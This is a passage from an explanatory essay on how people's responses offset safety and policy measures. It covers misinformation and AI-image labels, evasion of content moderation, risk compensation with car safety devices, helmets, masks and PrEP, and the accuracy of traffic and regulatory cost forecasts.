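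In a second experiment, with 1,568 people who share political content online, the researchers stamped "FALSE" in red on three-quarters of the false headlines. Participants would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in a group that saw no stamps. Averaged over all the false headlines, sharing fell from 29.8% to about 21%. It would have fallen to 19.5% if the unstamped ones had not gained credibility, so that gain cancelled about 16% of the reduction.

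That is a modest loss, but the experiment covered far more of the false headlines than a real platform is likely to manage. If the effect on each headline stayed the same, putting warnings on fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false news overall. The effect might well shrink if readers knew that few headlines had been checked. Stamping "TRUE" on most of the true headlines also fixed the problem in the experiment. People no longer took a missing stamp as a sign of approval, and the unstamped headlines lost their advantage.

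### Labels on AI-generated images

Platforms now face the same problem with labels for AI-generated content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the United States and Europe true and false claims, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. Labelling the AI images slightly raised the share of accompanying false claims that participants correctly rejected, from 82.1% to 84.9%.

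However, the labels also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. This isn't a direct replication of Pennycook's result, because an AI label indicates how someone made an image, not whether the claim beside it is true, though participants seem to have treated it as a judgement on the claim. An earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi put AI labels on headlines and found no such effect on unlabelled headlines, so the response may depend on the kind of content.

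The labels are also easy to avoid. Most platforms rely mainly on users to declare AI content. Some also read information that AI tools store in the image file, but a screenshot of the image won't include it. YouTube has begun to mark some videos as "Captured with a camera", which is closer to the "TRUE" stamp that worked in Pennycook's study.

Warnings can still be useful. Reynolds (2024), in *Fact checks work*, describes research which found that they make people less likely to believe and share false posts, even people who distrust fact-checkers.

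### Would weaker moderation be better?

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compares eating-disorder posts on three platforms and suggests that restricting content can be worthwhile because users don't get round every restriction. The study collected 2.6 million tweets, about 15,000 TikTok videos and nearly 400,000 Reddit posts and comments. Twitter, now X, did little to restrict such material. Reddit had banned forums that promoted eating disorders in 2018, and TikTok redirected searches for terms such as "ana", short for anorexia, to mental health resources.

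On Twitter, users who promoted anorexia mostly retweeted one another and had little contact with other groups. Their hashtags were often explicit and led to other hashtags that glorified self-harm. On Reddit, forums about eating disorders had many links to forums on fitness, diet and mental health. On TikTok, hashtags were more about recovery.

The researchers credit moderation for the difference, but the platforms also differ in their users and design. They found the tweets and videos by searching for known terms, which would tend to miss people who have switched to coded language. They also read only the text that came with the TikTok videos, not the videos themselves. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a study of recovery content on TikTok, notes that material promoting eating disorders now takes subtler forms on mainstream platforms, such as calorie counts and comparisons of body shape. The evidence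 that moderation prevents echo chambers is therefore suggestive at best, but it counts against the idea that restrictions achieve nothing.

Some of the people who evaded TikTok's filters seem to have been trying to recover from eating disorders. Lerman and colleagues found misspelled hashtags such as "edrecocery" on videos about recovery. If the people posting these videos were avoiding the filter, counting every evasion as harm would exaggerate how much evasion offsets the filter's benefits.

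### What the platforms count

Platforms tend to publicise their rules and how often they enforce them. Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr announced their 2012 measures in blog posts and press statements, and Gerrard argues that blocking hashtags showed critics that the companies were taking the problem seriously. TikTok's reported figure for eating-disorder violations rose from 0.087% in 2023 to 3.669% in early 2024, which Lerman and colleagues take as a sign of greater effort. The 42-fold rise could also reflect new rules, a different way of counting or more harmful videos. The figure doesn't measure how many such videos TikTok missed, or whether the people who posted them came back with new spellings.

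Reddit had a strong reason to watch for copycat forums on its own site, but much less reason to care what its former users did on Voat. University researchers tracked the users who left Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had to write their own software to collect posts from the new sites, and could match only about a fifth of the Trump site's users to an old Reddit account.

It is harder to say whether the platforms underestimated these responses, because the 2012 announcements that Gerrard describes contain rules but no forecasts of their effect. The companies almost certainly knew that users might try to get round the rules. MySpace and Yahoo had policed the same kind of content years earlier, and researchers have described users of this content as playing "an elaborate game of cat and mouse" with the authorities.

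## Do protective devices make people careless?

A driver who is more likely to survive a crash may take less trouble to avoid one. This is called risk compensation. It differs from the way users of a social media platform get round its rules, because a device such as a padded dashboard forbids nothing. Researchers expected risk compensation long before most modern safety devices existed. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes a 1938 paper in which Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn how quickly the car could stop and leave a correspondingly smaller gap.

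### Peltzman and the car safety rules

From the mid-1960s, US rules required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and steering columns that absorb some of the force of a crash. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure their effect. Using accident data for 1947 to 1972, he worked out how the death rate before the rules had varied with alcohol, speed, income, the number of young drivers, the cost of accidents and a trend over time. He then projected that pattern forward and compared it with the actual death rate under the rules. He found no sign that the rules had saved lives overall, and concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Critics of regulation still quote this line, for example in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023).

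In Peltzman's model, drivers accept a higher risk of accidents in exchange for what he called "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. A safer car reduces the risk at any given intensity, so drivers choose to drive more intensely. The theory predicts that this will offset some of the safety gain, but not how much. His estimate that the offset was close to 100% came only from his data.

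Suppose the new equipment makes a crash 20% less likely to kill someone in the car. Deaths in cars will then stay level only if drivers have 25% more crashes (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). A padded dashboard doesn't protect pedestrians, so the extra crashes should kill more of them. Peltzman reported that deaths shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents damaging only property increased. Researchers have since usually tested for risk compensation by looking at deaths outside the car.

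Peltzman's result depended heavily on the projection. According to Vrolix, a 1984 study by Crandall and Graham extended the data to 1981 and allowed for car weight, the share of trucks and the kinds of road people used. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved in cars. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) had already cited several studies in which belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths in crashes.

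*Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) took a more direct approach, comparing cars that met the standards with cars that didn't. It used data on 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978, and allowed for their type and age. The regulated cars had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile, and the study estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths. The regulated cars also killed somewhat fewer pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas they should have killed more if Peltzman's explanation were right.

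### A thermostat for risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. He argued that people have a target level of risk and keep comparing it with the risk they feel. If a safer road or car makes them feel less risk than their target, they take more chances until the two match again. Wilde therefore expected people to offset practically all of the safety gain in the long run unless a measure changes the target itself, for instance by rewarding drivers who don't crash.

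Supporters of the idea that drivers aim for a fixed level of risk often cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, but accident rates were back at their old level within about a year. This shows that frightened drivers take more care, but not that they have a fixed target, because the new arrangement became less dangerous as drivers became less afraid of it.

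The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) explains that Wilde's theory concerns accidents per *hour* on the road. The fall in US deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023, therefore doesn't refute it by itself. If drivers used safer cars to go twice as fast at the same hourly risk, deaths per mile would halve, which is consistent with the theory.

Average speeds would have had to rise more than fourfold to explain the American figures in this way, and they plainly haven't, so the hourly risk must have fallen a great deal too. Wilde's defenders can reply that the target has fallen, but Vrolix cites the objection that the theory gives no way to measure the target or explain how people set it. If any lasting improvement can be taken as proof that the target moved, nothing could refute the theory. A fair test would randomly assign a device that shouldn't change the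 target and count accidents over a long enough period.

### Munich's taxis

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking and let the driver steer during a hard stop. They had shown clear advantages on test tracks, and one forecast from crash records was that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes in Germany by 10% to 15%. Wilde predicted that the benefit would disappear. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) tested his prediction by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without the brakes.

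Antilock brakes appear to have made taxi drivers less careful. In the accident data for 1981 to 1983, cabs with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Observers in 1985 and 1986 found that drivers with antilock brakes went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision.

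Unlike most cases in earlier sections, this study has a forecast, an outcome and a random comparison. However, a taxi fleet has few severe crashes, so a real reduction of 10% would be hard to detect. Taxi drivers also have more to gain from hurrying than most people do.

For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, Sagberg and colleagues (1997) filmed taxis on the road between Oslo and its airport. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front by an average of 2.2 seconds and those without by 2.8, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 km/h. The study did not assign cabs to drivers at random, so impatient drivers may have chosen cabs with antilock brakes.

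The benefits of antilock brakes were also much smaller than expected in American crash data. NHTSA notes that an apparent increase in single-car crashes almost completely offset the gains. Drivers may have driven faster, or they may have braked in a panic, found that they could still steer, and steered off the road. Evans and Gerrish found in 1996 that on wet roads cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. Carelessness isn't needed to explain the increase in being hit from behind, since a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room.

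### Racing drivers and roofers

Stock-car racing removes some of these complications, because similar cars go round the same tracks and officials record every crash. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the main American series. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) quotes their estimate that a 10% improvement in the safety of the cars led to about 2% more reckless driving. If recklessness raises the number of crashes in proportion, then

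injuries = 0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918

so injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, an offset of 18%. A later study by Andrew Maness of 662 races between 1994 and 2013 put the response as high as 3.8%, according to Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014). That would make the offset about 34%.

*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that after NASCAR introduced a restraint to support drivers' heads and necks, accidents on the track increased, and so did the risk to spectators and pit crews, who had no such protection. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) reported that crashes became more common in the five years after Dale Earnhardt's fatal crash in 2001, but driver injuries fell and nobody died in about 3,000 crashes. NASCAR also cushioned the track walls and strengthened the seats during those years.

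*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that changes in driver behaviour fully offset Formula One's safety changes between 1963 and 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged. Racing drivers probably respond more strongly than people driving to work, though, because taking risks helps them win.

Roofers may also take more risks when they have protective equipment. *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, by de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, describes an experiment in which people laid shingles on a real sloping roof while a virtual-reality display made it seem 20 feet high. With guardrails and a fall-arrest harness, they stepped closer to the edge and leaned over it more, and their risk-taking rose by as much as 55%. If the equipment prevents 90% of the harm from falls, and a 55% increase in risk-taking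 means 55% more falls, the added risk-taking offsets only 0.55 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 6%, of the equipment's benefit.

### Seat belts on public roads

Several early studies of seat-belt laws seemed to support Peltzman. After Britain's law took effect in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin were cautious about blaming the belts for the increase in deaths.

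Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), had a better comparison, because American states passed their laws at different times. They used data on belt use and deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison of belt use and deaths can make belts appear to cause the deaths. To avoid this, they used the laws to predict how many people wore belts, and tested whether the predicted changes affected deaths. Belts clearly saved people in cars and had no significant effect on deaths among everyone else.

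Even so, raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save an estimated 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's forecast of 5,536. The offset formula gives 46% to 73%. Drivers may have become careless in ways that endangered only themselves and their passengers, which a count of pedestrian deaths would miss. Or the government's forecast may have been too high to begin with, like the forecasts for insulating houses in Michigan.

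Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019 and used newer statistical methods. Where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, the law cut deaths among people in cars by 5% to 9%, and the reduction lasted at least four years. Most of their estimates showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars, but a few showed an increase, mainly when the researchers gave more weight to populous states.

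Even if a seat belt law did increase deaths outside vehicles, the increase would probably cancel only a small part of the law's benefit. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 people a year died in vehicles and 5,000 outside them. If a law cut deaths in vehicles by 8% and raised deaths outside them by 10%, it would prevent 2,800 deaths and cause 500, cancelling 18% of the gain. Deaths outside vehicles would have to rise by more than half to cancel all of it.

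Some people do drive differently when they wear a seat belt. In a 1994 Dutch experiment by Janssen, people who didn't normally wear one drove faster when the researchers made them buckle up, and in a follow-up they were still driving faster and closer to the car in front. But most drivers in countries with belt laws have worn belts for years and hardly think about them.

### Bicycle helmets

The evidence for a behavioural response is even weaker for cyclists. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies, of which eighteen did not support risk compensation, three were mixed and two supported it. In ten of the studies helmet wearers behaved more safely, but this may be because careful people are more likely to buy helmets. Only three studies compared the same cyclists with and without a helmet, and the reviewers counted all three against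 risk compensation.

One of those three can be read another way. Cyclists who usually wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while those who weren't used to helmets rode at the same speed either way. The reviewers argue that slowing down without a helmet doesn't show that people speed up when they first put one on. That's correct, and whether new wearers speed up is the question that matters for a helmet law. But the regular wearers still rode faster with a helmet than without one, so it seems too strong to say the helmet made no difference to them.

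Both supportive studies came from one British laboratory. In the first, motorists left less room when overtaking the researcher Ian Walker if he was wearing a helmet, which would be a response by people the helmet doesn't protect. A later analysis found that the effect disappeared when it counted only whether drivers had left at least a metre. In the second, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants wore an eye tracker attached to either a helmet or a baseball cap and were told only about the eye tracker. Those in helmets took more risks in a computer game about inflating a balloon. A helmet offers no protection in such a game, so this isn't risk compensation in the usual sense, and the task is very different from riding in traffic.

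Helmet laws may also change how many people cycle. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review of earlier meta-analyses, notes that the number of cyclists can fall after such a law, though not necessarily for long. A drop in cycling would reduce head injuries without making any ride safer, so the law would seem more effective than it was.

### When experts expected too much

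Forecasters sometimes overestimate behavioural responses too, so it would be wrong to mark down every safety estimate. In early 2020, for example, the World Health Organization warned that face masks could give the public a false sense of security and lead people to neglect hand-washing and distancing.

Eleni Mantzari, James Rubin and Theresa Marteau examined this worry in the *BMJ* that summer. They found six randomised trials of masks in the community, covering more than 2,000 households, that had also measured hand hygiene. None showed that masks made people wash their hands less, and in two the mask groups reported washing more. The trials hadn't measured physical distancing. The researchers thought the idea of risk compensation had become a greater danger to public health than the behaviour itself, because it delayed useful measures.

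They were right about hand-washing, but later work suggests that masks do affect how close people stand to each other. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, published in 2023, found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, and concluded that this offset the mask's protection "at best" partially. By contrast, de la Garza and colleagues mention an early study in which people who chose to wear masks outdoors kept farther away from others, though those people may have been more careful anyway.

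Parents and conservative groups had a similar fear about vaccination against HPV, the sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancer. They worried that it would encourage girls to have sex earlier or less safely. In 2015, Leah Smith and colleagues tested this with records of about 260,000 girls in Ontario, comparing those born just late enough to qualify for the province's free vaccination programme with those slightly too old for it. The vaccine had no detectable effect on pregnancies or other sexually transmitted infections. They estimated a 4% fall, with a margin of error from a 19% fall to a 14% rise. Most vaccine researchers had not shared the fear, so this is a weaker example of expert error than masks.

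### Drugs that prevent HIV

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Those who predicted that PrEP would change people's behaviour were right. Martin Holt and colleagues surveyed gay and bisexual men in Sydney and Melbourne and found that the share taking PrEP rose from 2% to 24% between 2013 and 2017, while the share who always used condoms with casual partners fell from 46% to 31%.

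New HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men still fell by 25% in New South Wales, where the government rolled out PrEP quickly from 2016. Andrew Grulich and colleagues counted 295 in the year before the rollout and 221 in the year after.

Better testing and treatment were also reducing HIV at the time, so the strongest evidence comes from PROUD, an English trial that reported in 2015. It gave 544 men the drug either immediately or after a year's wait, and the men knew which group they were in. In a placebo trial, participants don't know whether they are protected, so any change in behaviour should be the same in both groups and comparing them can't detect it. Over the first year of PROUD, three of the men who got the drug immediately caught HIV, compared with 20 of those who were waiting. This 86% reduction already includes the effect of any risk compensation.

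PrEP is so effective against HIV that even a large increase in exposure offsets little of its benefit. If it blocks 95% of infections and the men who take it double their exposure, the offset is 1 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%. But it does nothing against syphilis or gonorrhoea, so any extra exposure to those raises the risk of infection. *Give PrEP a chance* (2019) argues for giving up the idea of risk compensation in HIV prevention altogether. The case for the drug is overwhelming, but dropping the idea would be a mistake if it meant no longer counting the other infections.

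### When to expect a response

The behavioural responses described here range from no detectable change, for the HPV vaccine, to a change that may have cancelled nearly all the benefit of antilock brakes. It is uncommon for behaviour to cancel the whole benefit, and the clearest cases come from people who drive for a living. This range can help a forecaster predict the response to the next device only if something distinguishes the devices that people respond to.

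Hedlund, in a lecture to a world conference on injury prevention in 2000, proposed four conditions. People are unlikely to compensate if they don't notice the measure, if it doesn't affect them, if they have no motive to change what they do, or if someone controls their behaviour too tightly for them to change it. Applied to two of the devices above, the conditions come out like this:

| Condition | Antilock brakes in a taxi | Seat belt in a private car |
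|---|---|---|
| Does the driver notice it? | Yes, at the first hard stop on a wet road | Yes at first, less once it is a habit |
| Does it affect the driver? | Yes, the car stops and steers differently | Only slightly, since the car handles as before |
| Is there a motive to change? | A strong one, because faster trips mean more fares | A weaker one, to save a few minutes |
| Is the driver free to change? | Largely | Largely |

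The brakes meet all four conditions and the belt meets only some of them, which fits the results from Munich and from American seat-belt laws. It also fits Janssen's finding, because people who have just started wearing a belt notice it most. Other researchers distinguish more simply between devices that prevent crashes and devices that make crashes less harmful. An airbag, for instance, gives the driver no feedback until the crash. Early studies did find more aggressive driving in cars with airbags, but *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023), a study of driver-assistance systems, cites later work that attributed this to the kind of people who bought those cars.

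Drivers may respond to a safety device even when they can't feel its effect on the car. In NASCAR, crashes increased after drivers began using head restraints, although the restraints don't change how a car handles. The prize money presumably gave drivers enough motive to take more risks despite the lack of feedback.

Hedlund had seen most of the evidence on brakes and belts before he drew up the conditions, so the fact that they fit those devices is weak evidence for them. PrEP and the HPV vaccine are fairer tests because they came later. A man taking PrEP has to remember his pills, knows what they are for, and often has a strong motive to stop using condoms. A girl vaccinated at 13 may barely remember it a few years later, and few teenagers were avoiding sex for fear of cervical cancer. The conditions therefore predict that PrEP will change behaviour and that the vaccine will change it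 little or not at all, which is what happened. The conditions fit masks less well. Masks are easy to notice, people had every reason to want to get closer to their friends, and outdoors hardly anyone stopped them, but the response still seems to have been modest.

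## Is the neglect systematic, or are only the failures remembered?

The forecasts made for highways, levees and antibiotics are standard examples of ignoring behaviour, and they became so because the results disappointed people. When a forecast allows for a behavioural response and gets it roughly right, people have no reason to cite it. Even a long list of failures therefore can't show how often forecasters ignore behaviour.

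A hypothetical example shows how such a list can mislead. Suppose 100 safety fixes each provoke a strong behavioural response. Forecasters allow for the response in 80 cases and leave it out in 20. The 80 fixes turn out about as expected, and hardly anyone writes about them. The other 20 disappoint, and a critic collects the ten worst for a book. Forecasters neglected the response in every case in the book, but in only a fifth of the 100 cases.

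*The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) calls this error "sampling on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain. Its example is a researcher who studies successful entrepreneurs, finds that most are optimists, and never looks at the optimists who failed.

Overestimating behavioural responses leaves even less evidence. If officials reject a fix because they expect it to make people careless, nobody finds out whether it would have. In the invented example, officials might also have rejected 50 other fixes for this reason, and a critic looking for disappointing results would find none of them.

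A better test compares a large set of forecasts, selected regardless of how they turned out, with the outcomes. Researchers have done this for transport projects and government regulations.

### Forecast and actual traffic

Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 road and rail projects in 14 countries. They chose projects that had good data, whether or not the forecasts had been right, so the sample isn't just a list of failures. It isn't random, though, because agencies that keep good records may also make better forecasts.

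On the 183 road projects, traffic in the first year was on average 9.5% higher than forecast. Half of the forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, with no significant difference between how many were too high and how many were too low. Leaving out induced travel should make forecasts too low, so the average error is in the expected direction. First-year counts would also miss most of the response, which grows over several years.

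But forecasts can be too low for other reasons. Danish forecasters assumed that the fall in traffic after the oil crises of the 1970s would last. It didn't, and in the second half of the 1980s their forecasts were off by 55%.

More recent figures are weaker evidence of the same error. Among 1,291 road projects in the United States and northern Europe, most of which opened after 2002, traffic was about 6% below forecast. Without the high unemployment that followed the 2008 financial crisis, it would have been about 1% above forecast. Roads with added capacity carried slightly more traffic than forecast, while resurfaced roads carried less. We would expect this difference if forecasters were still leaving out some induced travel, since resurfacing adds no lanes, but the two kinds of project also differ in other ways.

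Planners also have to forecast what will happen if they don't build. Nicolai (2014), in *Study Finds Traffic Forecasts Consistently Overestimating Congestion*, describes a study that compared such forecasts for Danish and English road projects with the actual traffic. The forecasts overestimated congestion, as one would expect if they left out drivers who avoid crowded roads. Slower economic growth than planners assumed could have had the same effect.

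Rail forecasts were wrong in the other direction. Passenger numbers were on average 51% below forecast, or 40% below if two unusual German projects are included. Rail planners have to predict how many people will switch from cars and buses to a new line. They predicted far more switching than happened, and some slanted the figures deliberately. So transport planners seem to underestimate one behavioural response and greatly overestimate another.

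### What regulations turn out to cost

Before a government orders firms to pollute less, its analysts estimate the cost of compliance, usually by assuming that firms will use existing technology. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such estimates with later studies of the actual costs of 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. The estimate of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

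Firms often find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. When the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations, analysts thought that older boilers could burn a mixture with at most 5% low-sulphur coal, but experiments at some plants showed that 40% would work. Harrington and colleagues' 1999 discussion paper, an earlier version of the study, also describes a proposed limit on the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene. Officials expected the limit to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers took precautions and only three cows had to be destroyed.

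However, a cost estimate can also be too high because the rule achieved less than planned. Industry spent far less than expected on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many firms didn't fully comply. The analysts had overlooked a response too, but this one reduced the benefit along with the cost. Other overestimates had nothing to do with behaviour. Analysts of a rule on cotton dust, for example, overestimated how many workers it would affect.

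The cost per unit of pollution removed is a better guide to whether firms found cheaper methods. The two main American regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, overestimated this cost about as often as they underestimated it.

Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, were the exception. Agencies overestimated the costs of seven of the eight such rules in the 1999 version. A firm that can sell its spare permits has a motive to look for cheaper ways to cut pollution and the freedom to choose among them. Motive and freedom are also two of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation, so they may help to predict favourable responses too. Eight rules is a small number, though, and Harrington and colleagues suspect that economists study this kind of rule more often because they like it.

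Two of the eight rules were charges for driving into Singapore and Bergen, Norway. In both cases the authorities underestimated the resulting reductions, presumably because drivers changed their habits more than expected.

A newer review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), examined studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in ways substantially different from what the agency had expected. A forecast that is wrong about behaviour can still come close on cost if its errors cancel, and only a few of the studies measured total cost, so it is hard to say how much these mistakes mattered.

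Both reviews cover only rules that had a follow-up study, and researchers may prefer to study rules with surprising results. Asking experts to recall cases doesn't solve the problem. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts, and some were sure there was detailed evidence that the estimate for a particular rule was wrong. For several of those rules, the team couldn't find any such evidence.

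### How common are helpful responses?

After studying 11 development projects, the economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that planners underestimate the difficulties of a project but underestimate people's ability to overcome them even more. He called this the "Hiding Hand", because it hides obstacles that would have stopped planners from starting.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested the idea on 327 large infrastructure projects, using first-year traffic or power generation to measure benefits. In only 22% of the projects, benefits exceeded their forecast by more than costs did. One was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but had benefits 90% above forecast. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), a reply to critics, Flyvbjerg accepts that such cases happen but not that they are typical.

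That seems right about how projects turn out, but 22% may understate how often people respond helpfully. Engineers might solve a dozen unexpected problems on a railway that still goes over budget and runs half empty, and the project would count as a failure in the test.

Crime prevention provides a more direct measure. When a shop or a car park improves its locks or lighting, people commonly expect offenders to go somewhere else. In 102 evaluations of such measures, researchers made 574 observations that could have detected this. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of them. In another 27%, the benefit spread to places or crimes the measure hadn't targeted, perhaps because some offenders gave up and others didn't know where the protection ended. A forecaster who assumes that crime outside the protected place will stay the same is therefore wrong about half the time, but underestimates that crime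 almost as often as they overestimate it.

Forecasters miss farmers who save their cattle and offenders who give up, as well as people whose responses spoil a fix. Optimism alone would mainly hide the responses that spoil a fix, so these errors suggest a more general tendency to assume that behaviour won't change. Optimism or deliberate distortion better explains forecasts for large building projects, which tend to understate costs and overstate benefits. By contrast, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein report that small studies of US regulations found errors in both directions and no systematic bias in the estimates of net benefits.

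### Six fields compared

| Field | Fixed-behaviour estimate | Main response | Measured size | Who warned, and when | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency | Machines run as much as before on less fuel | More use, and more spending on other things | Offset of about 10% for US cars, perhaps over 50% across the economy | Jevons, 1865; Khazzoom, 1980 | Omitted from many global scenarios, included in US car rules |
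| Highway widening | The same trips, with more room | More and longer trips | Offset of roughly 40% to 100% | Downs, 1962 | Omitted |
| Levees | The same buildings flood less often | More building, less insurance | Homebuilding over 50% faster, but probably a small offset | McGee, 1891; White, 1945 | Omitted in 1936, later counted as a benefit |
| Antibiotics | The drugs go on working | Bacteria become resistant | 1.14 million deaths in 2021, offset unknown | Fleming, 1945; Barber, 1948 | Disregarded |
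| Content moderation | Banned or false posts lose their audience | New spellings, new sites, more trust in unlabelled posts | Offset of nearly 60% for one Reddit ban, 16% for one test of warnings | MySpace and Yahoo had met evasion years before 2012 | Unclear, for lack of published forecasts |
| Protective devices | Fewer injuries from the same behaviour | Faster or closer driving | From nothing detectable to nearly the whole benefit | Gibson and Crooks, 1938 | Omitted for antilock brakes, exaggerated for masks |

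These fields are well known partly because something went wrong in them, so counting the rows won't give a failure rate. But the dates of the warnings count against ignorance as the main explanation, though they are easy to get wrong. Gibson and Crooks warned of risk compensation in 1938, well before officials wrote the car safety rules of the 1960s. *Does vaccination elicit risk compensation?*, for example, credits Peltzman with first proposing the idea in 1975, which wrongly implies that nobody had warned those officials.

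The case against road planners is strong because it doesn't depend on selecting disappointing roads. Handy, Kim and Byrd reviewed every regional planning agency in California and found the omission in all the four-step models. In 1995 the Transportation Research Board (TRB), which advises American transport agencies, warned that forecasting models did not properly account for how new capacity affects car ownership, the number of trips or the time of day people travel. Twenty-five years later, Volker and colleagues found that planners still often ignored or underestimated induced travel.

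Disappointing energy savings are poor evidence that engineers forgot about behaviour, since rebound explained very little of the shortfall that Christensen and colleagues studied in Illinois. Global energy scenarios are better evidence of neglect, because they omit much of the economy-wide rebound.

The original failure to account for behavioural responses to levees is well documented, but the famous disasters probably make the typical loss of protection from those responses look larger than it is. Antibiotic resistance did enormous harm even though doctors and drug companies knew about it. Social media companies may have privately predicted evasion quite accurately.

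People in public health sometimes overestimate behavioural responses to safety measures. The World Health Organization's warning about masks is one example. *A Decade of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis (PrEP)* describes evidence that some American health workers may be reluctant to prescribe the HIV-prevention drug because they think it will encourage risky sex. In their *BMJ* article, Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau cite recent reviews of helmets, PrEP, the HPV vaccine and circumcision to prevent HIV, none of which found good evidence of risk compensation.

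People may still change their behaviour when they feel protected. The PrEP review included placebo trials, which can't detect such a response. *Questioning risk compensation*, a Danish study, notes that condom use fell and other sexually transmitted infections rose as PrEP spread, though it is unclear whether PrEP was the cause. The doctors who hesitated may well have been right to expect some change in behaviour, but wrong to expect it to outweigh the protection against HIV.

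## Which habits of thought and method leave the response out?

The sociologist Robert Merton suggested several reasons for errors like these in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). People sometimes know too little to foresee what their actions will do, and may not have time to learn more. They also make mistakes, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider other consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may feel bound by their values to act whatever the consequences. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. Merton thought socialist warnings of growing misery had encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the trend.

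Ignorance can't explain much of the failure to anticipate how people would respond to highways or antibiotics, because the warnings came early. The habit of expecting old patterns to continue and the desire for immediate results are better explanations. But Merton's article is an essay without measurements, so we can't tell from it how much each reason matters. He also warned against assuming that unforeseen effects are always bad.

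### Old data and new policies

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas applied a similar argument to the statistical models that governments used to plan policy. Years of higher inflation had tended to be years of lower unemployment, so it seemed that a government could create jobs by accepting some inflation. Lucas argued that this pattern depended on what workers and firms expected prices to do. If a government kept inflation high on purpose, workers and firms would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the extra jobs would disappear. Economists use the term *Lucas critique* for the general point that a relation measured under one policy may fail under another because people adjust to the new policy.

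The German forecast of fewer severe crashes with antilock brakes came from the crash records of people who mostly drove with ordinary brakes and knew that their wheels might lock. But Munich's taxi drivers drove differently once they had the new brakes. More records of the same kind would have made the forecast look more precise without fixing this weakness.

### A vote for the worse game

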